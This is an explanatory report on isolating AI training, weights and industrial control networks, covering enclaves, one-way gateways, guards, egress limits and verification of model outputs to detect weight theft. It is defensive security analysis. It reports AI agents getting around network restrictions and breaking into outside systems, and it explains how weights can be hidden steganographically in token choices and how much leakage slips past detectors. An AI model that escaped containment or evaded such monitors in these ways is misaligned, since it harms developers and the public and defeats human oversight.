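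A team could recover some of this speed by getting one flexible program signed. Researchers could then choose which part of the model to examine and which text to feed it by changing settings rather than code. But a program with more settings has more behaviours to check. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker may combine several authorized operations to get data out.

Other research can stay fast on the wider network, where people can try out code that hasn't had full human review and AI models can write and run their own experiments in confined machines with few privileges. A team could develop a new training method there on a small model and take only the finished method into an enclave.

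Moving large amounts of data between sites is harder. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and transfers that exceed its outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media. When developers spread one training run over several data centres, the centres normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible under their rules, and offer only a speculative alternative in which couriers carry the updates once a day.

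Data from outside first goes into a physically separate staging area. Software screens it for material that could corrupt a model or manipulate one that reads it, and people review what the software flags. A researcher who finds a useful dataset therefore can't count on using it the same day. Screening can still miss material made by a skilled attacker, because nobody has a reliable way to detect it. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the open questions.

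Anyone using the isolated network must also work in a shielded area with no wireless devices and no windows except those that safety codes require. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs a constant escort. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough for this without the government's help.

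Several senior security staff at AI companies contributed to the draft, with a disclaimer in the acknowledgments that this doesn't imply endorsement. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. Those trials could show how long testing and signing take in practice, which matters more to researchers than almost any other figure in the scheme.

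### Why ideas are harder to isolate

A developer can protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead, because a rival who learns how it trained a model may be able to train a similar one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to this know-how. It counts 44 ways to steal the know-how and proposes five security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

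Ideas are hard to isolate because the same technique may appear in source code, a planning document, a chat message and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND had already made this point about a model's architecture, the structure that developers choose before training. An engineer can remember it, and many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. Limits on outgoing data don't protect ideas either, because ideas, like Millen's encryption key, are too small.

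Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The third adds formal classification, divided networks and measures against insiders. At the top two levels, a company could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might require government support and years of preparation.

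Such restrictions may hurt research more than an enclave does. An enclave makes it slower to run certain programs, but researchers can still discuss the results over lunch. Under strict compartments, one team may spend months on a problem that another has already solved, because nobody is allowed to tell them. The company may also struggle to hire people who want to attend conferences or work from home.

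Ideas are hard to keep secret because employees change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Armed forces have the same problem and still keep many secrets, partly because their staff accept that secrecy matters. A company can also slow the spread of an idea it can't stop, and a year's delay may be worth the expense in a fast-moving field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which ideas deserve protection. Applying the top level to everything would be very expensive, so a sensible company would reserve it for a few techniques that rivals are unlikely to discover soon.

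### A worked example with invented figures

RAND's levels help a developer match its defences to an attacker, but they don't determine how much function it should give up. One way to compare the options is to add the cost of lost function to the expected cost of a breach:

**total yearly cost = probability of a breach in a year × loss from a breach + yearly cost of lost function**

The figures in this example are invented. A company chooses between light, medium and strict isolation, and expects to lose $10 billion if somebody steals its model.

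| Isolation | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected breach cost | Lost function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | $1,000M | $50M | $1,050M |
| Medium | 3% | $300M | $200M | $500M |
| Strict | 1% | $100M | $900M | $1,000M |

Medium isolation reduces risk far more cheaply than strict isolation. Moving from light to medium removes seven percentage points of risk for an extra $150 million, or about $21 million per point. Moving from medium to strict removes two more points for another $700 million, or $350 million per point.

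The best level of isolation depends on how much a breach would cost. Strict isolation pays for itself when 2% of that loss exceeds $700 million, so the loss must be above $35 billion. At $35 billion, both options cost $1,250 million a year. Light isolation is the cheapest if a breach would cost less than about $2.1 billion. A company with several models could therefore reasonably keep an old one under light isolation and its newest one under strict isolation.

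Better engineering also changes how much isolation a developer should choose. Suppose that faster code signing and good local copies of outside resources cut the cost of strict isolation from $900 million to $400 million. The threshold then falls from $35 billion to $10 billion, even though the attackers and the value of the model stay the same. Making isolation less annoying can therefore improve security as much as strengthening the protections, because it makes the stricter option worth choosing.

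The probabilities are the weak part of the calculation. If the yearly risk of theft under medium isolation were 5% rather than 3%, the threshold would be $17.5 billion instead of $35 billion, and nobody can measure such a difference in advance. A company learns little from ten years without a known theft, because a 3% yearly risk would produce that record about 74% of the time.

Expert judgement is also least reliable for states, the attackers who matter most here. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about amateurs and criminals. Many said that the great majority of the most serious state attacks they know of never become public. Intrusions by advanced groups usually go undiscovered for years, so counting known cases underestimates the total. RAND's feasibility scores also describe a single operation. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a company faced twenty independent attempts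 in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

A second problem is that the company counts only its own loss. Suppose that a theft costs the company $10 billion and other people another $40 billion, perhaps because criminals use the model to attack hospitals and banks. Medium isolation now costs everyone combined $1,700 million a year, and strict isolation costs $1,400 million. The company's own costs are still $500 million for medium and $1,000 million for strict, so it chooses medium. Strict isolation would cost the company $500 million more a year but reduce outsiders' expected losses by $800 million.

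This is a reason for outsiders to take part in the decision, through regulation, insurance or conditions in government contracts. RAND similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that a security team's private view of the risks can affect many people outside the company, so officials need enough shared vocabulary to question it.

The comparison also treats each year separately, but a theft of weights is permanent. A company can't revoke a stolen model the way it can change a leaked password, although the model loses much of its commercial value once better ones are available. The $10 billion should therefore cover all future losses from a theft this year, and the company has to re-estimate it for each important model. The Task Force's plan for a six-month switch suits this uncertainty, because a company could prepare the buildings and hardware now and accept the daily burden of strict isolation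 only when a model becomes valuable or dangerous enough.

### Should AI data centres be air-gapped?

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that by October 2026, after several AI developers' agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access. Some people wanted companies to disconnect the data centres as well.

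InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarizes two objections that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised in Fortune to separating AI data centres from the internet. He argued that this would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, whether in Iowa or elsewhere in the world. He also doubted that the safety benefits would justify the operational burden for a company that did this alone.

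Whether researchers would have to move depends on where the company draws the boundary. If it encloses a single data centre, Adler is right that they would, because nobody outside could reach the machines. Thiergart and colleagues instead enclose a network of several sites, so a researcher could keep living in San Francisco. The researcher would still need to work in a shielded office, and the company would have to build the office and vet the people in it. The arrangement also relies on encrypted links between distant sites, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure such links against the most capable states. If nobody can, researchers may have to work next to the machines to be safe.

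InfoCom also describes a practical difficulty besides moving people, raised in posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer. He complained in September that nearly everything he wrote drew five to ten comments telling the company simply to unplug its models. He replied that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. With an air gap around all of this, people would have to transfer a great deal by hand. That is a good reason to make an inventory first, but it doesn't show that the remaining connections must reach the open internet. OpenAI itself replaced the live web with a large stored copy for training.

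Adler's doubt about acting alone applies more to some dangers than to others. If three companies with equally good models each use the medium isolation from the invented example, and thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 8.7% a year. It falls to 6.9% if one company adopts strict isolation, and to 3.0% if all three do. Each company's move lowers the risk by about two percentage points, so the first to act reduces it by about as much as each of the others.

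But a state that wants a powerful model may not care whose it is. It can study all three companies and attack the one with the weakest defences. If only one company isolates its model, the attack mostly shifts to a rival, and the public gains very little until the others follow. The first company keeps its model safe, but its research slows while its competitors continue as before. Adler's objection is most convincing in this case.

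This argument is less convincing when the danger comes from the company's own AI agents. If a developer stops its agents from reaching the internet, those agents can't break into anybody's systems, whatever its competitors do. This benefit doesn't depend on which company a thief targets.

Agents of this kind are the main concern of an open letter from October 2026 whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 experts from 34 countries signed it. They want organizations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks to initially air-gap those models by default. An international body would then standardize methods safe enough to allow more access, and would keep a record of containment failures.

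A common standard would partly answer Adler. It would spread the burden over all developers, so no company would fall behind by being careful. The practical difficulties would remain, though, and the letter's demand covers deployed models as well as those in testing. For models that customers use over the internet, the default would amount to a ban until the new methods were ready.

The letter also contains some evidence for a milder remedy. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter's signatories blamed some of the break-ins on lapses in standard security practice, which stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. If so, part of the benefit of an air gap was available with much less disruption. Air-gapping only the riskiest tests would also be much less disruptive than disconnecting a whole data centre. *Frontier AI Testing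 Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts suggested this in July, after OpenAI's agents got around ordinary network restrictions and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A test of hacking skills can run for days on dummy targets inside a closed network, while the staff who read the results keep working outside it.

A binding common rule looked unlikely in the United States when the letter appeared. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* says the Trump administration opposed any binding regulation that could slow innovation and favoured a voluntary code. Six large technology companies had signed a White House accord on AI safety a month earlier, but it had no formal means of enforcement. An American developer that chose strict isolation therefore had no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

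## Connecting industrial and classified networks without opening them

Operators of power stations, waterworks and classified government networks had to restrict their connections decades before AI companies did, so they have had longer to learn which links they can restore. They mostly use five methods: controlled links between parts of a network, one-way gateways, guards that check each message, supervised remote access, and scanned removable media. Each method allows some of the work that isolation prevents, but also gives attackers another possible target.

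Engineers call the computers that run physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from ordinary office computers.

### Zones and controlled links

On an undivided network of 50 machines, an intruder who takes over one machine can attack the other 49 directly. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, owners reduce this exposure by grouping machines with similar security needs into zones and letting data pass between zones only through controlled links, called conduits. If the 50 machines form ten zones of five, the intruder can attack only four directly and has to get through a conduit to reach the rest.

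Many owners arrange the zones by level, following the Purdue model. Sensors and valves are at Level 0, the controllers that run them at Level 1, the operators' screens at Level 2, site-wide records at Level 3, and the company's office network at Levels 4 and 5. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. A computer in the sales office can then fetch yesterday's output from a Level 3 server but can't send a command to a pump.

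Zones let the plant and the office exchange data again, though staff lose shortcuts such as changing a controller's settings from an office desk. The firewall between the zones is a new risk, because it is software that follows a list of rules, and one careless rule can undo the separation.

Agencies in seven countries agreed on further rules for these links in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2026. The document recommends that the plant start every connection itself. Its boundary then needs no open port, so an attacker who scans it from outside finds nothing to connect to. But a hostile program already inside the plant can start a connection too, and NIST suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. An owner can follow both recommendations by letting the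 plant connect only to destinations on a short allow-list.

Some firewalls also inspect the commands inside the traffic, so they can let an engineer read a pump's speed but not change it. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, which makes the firewall a valuable target.

Owners can create zones cheaply by configuring shared equipment to keep different groups' traffic apart. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and its foreign partners, rates this separation as minimally effective and accepts it only as an interim measure. It recommends separate switches, routers and computers for the most important systems, as well as backup generators that nobody can control from the office network.

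### One-way gateways

A typical one-way gateway has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has nothing that could send light back, so no setting can reverse the gateway. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but somebody can change its rules by mistake.

A plant that wants to share its readings can use one as follows:

1. The plant's historian, a database of past readings, passes new readings to a program at the sending end.
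2. That program numbers each file and sends it across without waiting for a reply.
3. A program at the receiving end checks for damage and gaps in the numbering, then adds the readings to a second historian outside the plant.
4. Office staff and outside engineers query the second historian.

NCSC recommends this arrangement. Staff can run almost any query on the copy that they could have run on the original, and an intruder who takes over the copy still can't reach the plant.

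In ordinary file transfer, the receiver confirms each piece, and the sender repeats anything the receiver hasn't confirmed. No confirmation can come back through a one-way gateway, so the sender has to repeat files in advance. Suppose that the link loses one file in 1,000 and the plant sends one file a second. Without repeats, about 86 files a day would disappear. If the plant sends three copies of each file and the losses are independent, all three copies fail with probability

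(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000.

The plant then loses one file about every 32 years, at three times the traffic.

An error-correcting code does the same job with less traffic. The sender can compute three extra files from each group of ten equal-sized files, and any ten of the thirteen are enough to reconstruct the originals. Reconstruction fails only if four or more go missing, which happens less than once in a billion groups. The extra files add 30% to the traffic, while sending three copies adds 200%.

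Both calculations assume independent losses, which is optimistic. If the receiving computer is down for five minutes a year, it misses everything sent in that time, including all three copies of a file if the plant sends them back to back. These outages alone lose about one file in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated rate. The plant can avoid most of this by sending the copies hours apart, though the office may then wait hours for a reading if the first copy is lost.

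With the gateway in place, outside engineers can again monitor the plant and plan maintenance, and security staff can receive its logs. Remote control, remote repair and automatic updates remain impossible because they require sending data into the plant. Staff outside may also trust old data, since a broken link and a quiet plant can look the same to them. To prevent this, the plant can send a short message every minute, so that the receiving program can raise an alarm when the messages stop.

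Installing a gateway on an existing link can also break the programs that use it. Many programs begin with a handshake, a short exchange of messages, and stop if they get no reply. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a gateway that drops handshakes can harm operations. Engineers therefore put a program at each end of the link that replies in place of the unreachable system.

The gateway on a secret network usually lets data in but not out, for the reasons given earlier. NCSC stresses that the hardware guarantees only the direction of flow and doesn't make the data safe. It recommends inward gateways for material that is hard to inspect, such as logs and recorded traffic going into an isolated security-monitoring network.

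A second gateway facing the other way lets requests go out and replies come back. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" when ordinary software on the trusted side handles the incoming data. The owner has then bought two pieces of special hardware that together recreate a two-way connection.

### Guards

A guard is a device that lets two separate networks exchange specific kinds of message in both directions. Unlike a firewall, which controls which services may communicate, a guard examines the information itself. It takes each message apart, checks the contents and builds a new message from the parts that pass, leaving behind anything hidden in the original's formatting or unused fields.

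A head office might send production orders to an isolated chemical works, each containing a product code, a quantity and a date. The guard checks that the code is one of 40, that the quantity is a whole number of tonnes from 1 to 500, and that the date is within the next 30 days. It then writes those three values into a new message and discards the original. Only 600,000 different orders are possible (about 19 bits of information), so programmers can thoroughly test the software that reads them.

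The guard can't verify that an order makes sense. An attacker who controls the office could order 500 tonnes of the wrong product, and the message would pass every check. The works still needs a person or a separate safety system to review unusual orders.

Outgoing messages are harder to check, because a guard has to judge whether they give away a secret. Engineers built the first guards in the late 1970s for classified systems, and one let email out only after a person had reviewed it. Later mail guards automated much of this review by checking addresses, secrecy labels, attachment types and digital signatures. They can also search for forbidden phrases, but an author who paraphrases a secret or labels a document wrongly can get it past them.

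A hostile program inside the network can deliberately leak some data even through a strict message format. If each outgoing message could take the same 600,000 possible values, the program could hide 19 bits in each, so the 512-bit key in Millen's example would fit into 27 messages.

Guards suit regular exchanges with a fixed format, such as orders, sensor readings and short reports. They suit free-form work less well. A spreadsheet may arrive without the macros that made it useful, and a document that needs human review may not arrive until the next day.

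The guard also becomes a target, since every hostile message reaches its checking software first. Builders keep that software small and separate it from the parts that handle network traffic, sometimes on another computer. For guards and similar equipment that takes in untrusted data, NCSC expects hardware to verify at least the data's structure before any software on the trusted side reads it. It also wants the checks to cover nested content. A text field may contain an encoded file, which a guard that checks only the text's length would let through.

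### Supervised remote access

A supplier who logs in to repair a turbine has to exchange commands and replies in an order that nobody can specify in advance, so gateways and guards don't help. Many owners used to give each supplier a private encrypted connection into the plant. If the plant's network was undivided, a supplier servicing one machine could reach all the others.

NCSC recommends that suppliers reach a plant's machines through a broker, a well-protected computer in a buffer network between the plant and the outside. The supplier connects to the broker, proves their identity with something stronger than a password, and asks for access. Once the plant's staff approve the session, the broker relays it to the one machine that needs work. Staff can watch and record the session, and they close the path when the job is finished. Because all suppliers use the same broker, the owner has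 only one entrance to update and monitor.

If a supplier needs remote access for two hours a month, the path is open about 0.3% of the time. That protects well against attackers who scan the internet for open connections, but much less against someone who has taken over the supplier's laptop and can wait for the next approved session. The plant's staff may also fail to recognize a harmful command, or see it too late.

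The owner gets remote repair back, but the supplier can no longer connect at any time. This restriction can delay an urgent repair, so some plants keep an emergency account that bypasses the usual controls. The NCSC accepts such accounts only for safety incidents, and wants any attempt to use one to trigger the highest level of alarm.

### Scanned removable media

A plant with no inward link still needs software updates, so staff carry them in by hand. They download the update on a connected computer, check the maker's digital signature, and copy the update to a drive that the plant owns. They scan the drive on a separate machine, known in Australian guidance as a "sheep dip", and test the update on spare equipment before installing it.

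Scanning files before bringing them into an isolated plant lets it receive updates and large files again, but slowly, and exposes it to whatever the scan misses. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the scanning machine may stop receiving updates when a site isolates itself, in which case its list of known malicious programs goes out of date just as the plant comes to depend on it. Checking the software maker's digital signature doesn't rely on such a list, but it fails if an attacker has broken into the maker and had a malicious version signed.

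Drives can also carry secrets out. Researchers discovered the malware ProjectSauron in 2016, after it had gone undetected for five years. It could move files from an isolated computer to a connected one by hiding them in a part of a USB drive that Windows didn't display. Plants that send data out through a one-way gateway can close this route with little inconvenience by forbidding staff to take used drives out of the building.

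Stuxnet crossed an air gap on removable media, but an air gap still keeps out most attackers. An attacker who can't connect to a system has to get a drive carried inside and write software that finds its target and works without further instructions. That takes far more money, time and knowledge of the plant than breaking in over the internet.

### Can isolation weaken security?

Microsoft's argument that separation can weaken security also applies to industrial plants. DNV, which sells security services to industry, also warns in *Air-gapped systems* about late updates and staff who trust the gap too much, and adds that outsiders can't monitor the system. The Australian Signals Directorate favours isolation but lists late updates and reduced outside visibility among the risks.

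If staff carry updates in to an isolated network once a month, an update waits up to 30 days, and 15 on average, before testing starts. Weekly deliveries cut the average to three and a half days but raise the number of trips from 12 a year to 52. If one trip in 1,000 brought in malware, the yearly chance of an infection would rise from about 1.2% to 5%. A sensible compromise is to deliver routine updates monthly and make special trips for fixes to flaws that an attacker could reach.

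Connected plants are often slow to update as well. NIST notes that OT equipment lasts a long time and that replacing it is sometimes neither affordable nor technically possible. NCSC describes operators who leave a known flaw in place because they can't interrupt the process. If a plant can stop for maintenance only twice a year, an update waits about three months on average, whether it arrives over the network or by hand. For that plant, an air gap adds little delay and removes most of the ways to exploit the flaw before the update fixes it.

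A one-way gateway can also restore some of the monitoring that isolation prevents. DNV objects that sending data to an outside monitoring centre diminishes the air gap. The gateway does add a link, but an attack can't enter through it. Specialists outside can see signs of an intrusion, although somebody on site still has to respond.

Complacency is harder to fix, because no device prevents it. People who assume nobody can get in see little reason to change default passwords or divide the internal network, so malware that arrives on a USB drive meets few obstacles. DNV gives no figures for how common this is. Owners can still guard against it by designing the internal network as if an intruder were already inside.

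DNV claims that no modern system is truly air-gapped, because there is usually some remote-access tool or a program that exchanges data with other systems. It cites no survey, so the claim shouldn't be taken as a measured rate of 100%. A system with such links isn't air-gapped by DNV's own definition, so the claim is really that owners use the word too loosely, which is plausible. Owners shouldn't treat a network diagram as proof of isolation, because it may omit a connection such as a forgotten radio link.

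To find such links, NCSC recommends scanning all of an organization's internet addresses, including unused ones, with the same kind of tool that attackers use to find exposed equipment. The scan finds machines visible from the internet but misses a cable between the plant and the office. To detect that kind of connection, the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends regularly trying to reach each network from the other, with an alert if an attempt succeeds.

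### Staying ready to disconnect

Recent official guidance recommends that connected plants be able to isolate themselves when needed. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate asked critical infrastructure operators in *CI Fortify* (2025) to develop the ability to cut vital OT off from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping essential services running, and to rebuild those systems quickly.

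The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own version in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the agency wants operators to plan for a scenario in which they can't trust their telephone, internet or equipment suppliers and attackers are already inside the OT network. The programme isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to influence insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

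On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint advice with Australia and other partners. Its example is a fictional electricity company that disconnects in five steps as the threat grows:

1. It stops staff at home from reaching the OT network.
2. It stops remote access from elsewhere on its own premises.
3. It cuts all links between OT and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' OT, such as those of neighbouring grid operators.
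5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The early steps cause little disruption and remove some of the easiest ways for attackers to get in. Later steps affect other companies and force people to do by hand what computers did automatically. The operator has to decide in advance which event triggers each step, to avoid arguing about it during an attack.

Three months is a demanding target. The two drifting clocks described earlier would start blocking logins just before the end of that period. The Australian Signals Directorate says plants often share services such as time signals, logins, name lookup and backups with their offices, and tells operators to build separate ones for OT. It recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may miss its dependence on another. Operators should also keep a paper copy of the plan in case they can't open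 the electronic one.

Some operators can't fully disconnect. A water company with hundreds of distant pumping stations may have to use a telephone company's lines to reach them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends treating such lines as hostile and encrypting the traffic with a dedicated device. Encryption protects the commands from tampering, but the company still loses contact if the line fails.

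Plants that have already divided their networks can disconnect more selectively in an emergency, which causes less disruption. NCSC explains that the operator of an undivided site can only cut everything, while an operator with separate controlled links can suspend one compromised supplier and leave the others connected. A site with one-way gateways can keep sending out readings even after cutting every other link.

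The July advice contains no results from a real plant that ran this way for three months. It is reasonable engineering, but operators will learn how much service they can maintain from their own tests.

### Using AI without giving it a way in

AI creates a new reason to connect a plant to outside networks. A model that learns what a healthy generator sounds like, for example, may detect a worn bearing weeks before it fails, but it needs a steady supply of readings. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, recommends pushing data out to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the OT network.

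A one-way gateway works well for predicting equipment failures. A generator's readings go out to a model, and if the model predicts a failure, a maintenance planner sees the warning and asks someone at the plant to check the generator. The plant gets most of the benefit, because a warning 30 days ahead doesn't need to arrive within seconds, but the model can't continuously adjust the generator.

CISA recommends against giving AI active control without human involvement, partly because a fault can escalate before operators notice it. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can invent plausible but false information. It expects these models to run mainly on the office network, using exported data. Simpler predictive models can also run inside the plant, and some modern controllers already contain small ones.

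Having a person check every warning helps only if most warnings deserve attention. Suppose a company has 100 generators, two of which fail each year, and the model raises a false alarm for each generator on one day in 1,000. It would produce about 37 false alarms a year, so even if it caught both failures, only about one alarm in 20 would be real. Staff might soon stop checking them. CISA therefore tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults before relying on such a system.

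Exporting readings to an AI model can also make them more sensitive. A single temperature reading is worthless to a competitor after a few minutes, but CISA warns that a model trained on years of readings may retain patterns that could reveal how the plant works. The plant's owner should know where the model runs and whether the supplier may train on the data.

Equipment makers can also undo the separation by accident. Some now sell OT devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to ask whether the device can run without constant access to the maker's servers, and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off. The plant also needs to keep working without those features, through conventional automation or by hand, so operators have to keep practising the manual skills that the AI made less necessary.

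In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of its OT security guide and proposed new or expanded advice on AI and cloud services. Until the revision is finished, U.S. plant owners have general principles for connecting AI to OT but few detailed technical standards. CISA notes that existing international AI standards mostly concern ordinary office systems.

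## Serving users without exposing the model's weights

A company that sells access to an AI model has to keep the weights, its most valuable files, in the memory of the machines that answer its customers. Those machines exchange data with millions of strangers, so the company can't isolate them the way a power station can, by sending readings out through a one-way gateway and letting almost nothing in.

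OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts model weights with cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the master keys of organizations that vouch for websites, which can be kept offline. Weights are of little use unless customers can query them and researchers can train with them, and both require networked machines.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The developer does have one advantage, which is that weights are huge and answers are short. An egress limit uses this by capping the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill 2 TB and the outgoing link carries at most one megabit per second, copying them takes

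(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

Over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second, the same copy takes 27 minutes. If a security team needs a week to notice the theft, it would lose all the weights on the fast link and about 4% of them on the slow one. A thief can cut the time on the slow link to 46 days by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, though this usually lowers the model's quality.

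Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Most of the roughly 100 controls in ASL-3 follow established practice, but in its report Anthropic described this one as more experimental and its first version as "preliminary". The company expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. It also had to find out what data was leaving and why, an inventory that Singapore's hospitals lacked.

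The limits were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's February risk report lists them among ten notable controls, and a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the next edition lists the same ten. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. It also hasn't disclosed the rate limit, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation above with real figures.

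ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic. According to the commentary, the company says no leading developer can yet stop them. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers.

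### Why a cap on total output protects little

The 185-day figure assumes the link carries hardly any legitimate traffic. A large service might generate 10 million tokens a second. At two bytes per token, that is 20 MB a second, or about 1.7 TB a day. A cap on the company's total output has to let all of this through, so a thief who could replace the answers with pieces of the weights would have the whole 2 TB in about 28 hours.

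A cap on each server works better. Suppose the service runs on 10,000 servers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second and capped at that rate. One hijacked server would need about 32 years to send out the weights, and a hundred would need 116 days. But all 10,000 together would need only 28 hours, and a thief who finds a flaw in software that every server runs may well hijack them all.

The developer can also handle answers separately from the servers' other outgoing traffic, such as logs, status reports and backups. It can limit all the other traffic to a megabit per second and send answers only through a gateway that matches each one to a customer's request. A thief can then no longer send the weights out as ordinary files, and has to disguise them as answers.

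### What the limits cost researchers

Customers' answers are small enough that they don't notice a well-designed egress limit, but researchers do because they move large files. During training they regularly save checkpoints (copies of the unfinished weights), and they may want to move one to another data centre to test it or continue training. At one megabit per second, a 2 TB checkpoint would take six months to transfer. Even 50 GB of experimental results would take more than four and a half days and leave no bandwidth for anyone else.

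A company can avoid most of this by putting several sites inside the boundary and keeping the links between them fast, though this gives a thief more places to start from. For the remaining transfers, it can lift the cap temporarily. Anthropic already requires an employee who wants access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An exemption from the cap could follow the same procedure. But at 10 gigabits per second, even half an hour without the cap is enough to copy all the weights, so the company should limit the exemption to a single destination and monitor the link until the cap is restored.

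OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes limiting where data can go rather than how fast it can leave. OpenAI's research clusters block all outgoing traffic except to an allow-list of internet addresses, which engineers keep short by using private connections to the cloud provider's services. Researchers can send large files quickly to approved destinations, but a thief who gains control of one can send data there just as quickly. OpenAI adds that research changes quickly and that exceptions, with compensating safeguards, are sometimes vital.

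### Checking that an answer really came from the model

A hijacked server could easily disguise weights as answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would fit. The server could write "big" to send a zero and "large" to send a one, and the customer would see a normal sentence. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that filters for strings of digits or improbable wording don't stop this, because the thief can stick to wording that a model is likely to produce. If each token could carry one hidden bit, the service generating 10 million tokens per second would leak 2 TB in under 19 days.

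Their defence relies on the fact that a model's choice of tokens looks random to the customer but comes from a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a number called a seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have written. The gateway therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server later recomputes a random sample of these records with a trusted copy of the model and flags tokens that don't match.

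Checking a response takes much less compute than generating it. A model has to write its tokens in order, but it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The company also needs to check only a sample. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in messages of 2 kB sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would cover about 1,000 of the bad ones every day. Customers don't wait for the checks, so the company can even air-gap the verification server without slowing the service.

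Honest servers don't match the recalculation perfectly. Because computers round off numbers, a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found such ambiguity at about 2% of tokens, and a thief can hide data there. On a model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's original capacity without being flagged. In the example above, the theft would take about 230 days instead of 28 hours.

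That result assumes that the logs and the verification server can be trusted, that the thief does not know which messages will be checked, and that no information leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as under 1% in their summary and 0.01% in their introduction. If false alarms occur independently for each token, a 500-token answer would have a 99% chance of containing at least one at a rate of 1%, and a 5% chance at a rate of 0.01%.

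Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. The rule raised a false alarm in nearly every series of 250 honest answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief used only plausible tokens, which the method classed as suspicious, not dangerous.

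Their own detector looks for a pattern across answers. They first measure how often an honest server produces a mismatch where the two leading tokens weren't close, since rounding rarely explains those. The detector then keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose that honest answers contain such a mismatch at most 2% of the time. At the largest step the method allows, a mismatch multiplies the score by 25.5 and an answer without one halves it. For honest traffic these changes average out:

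0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1.

The score therefore tends to grow only if mismatches become more common than they should be. The detector averages seven scores, each for a different definition of "close", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the customers' questions and the software stay similar to those used for calibration.

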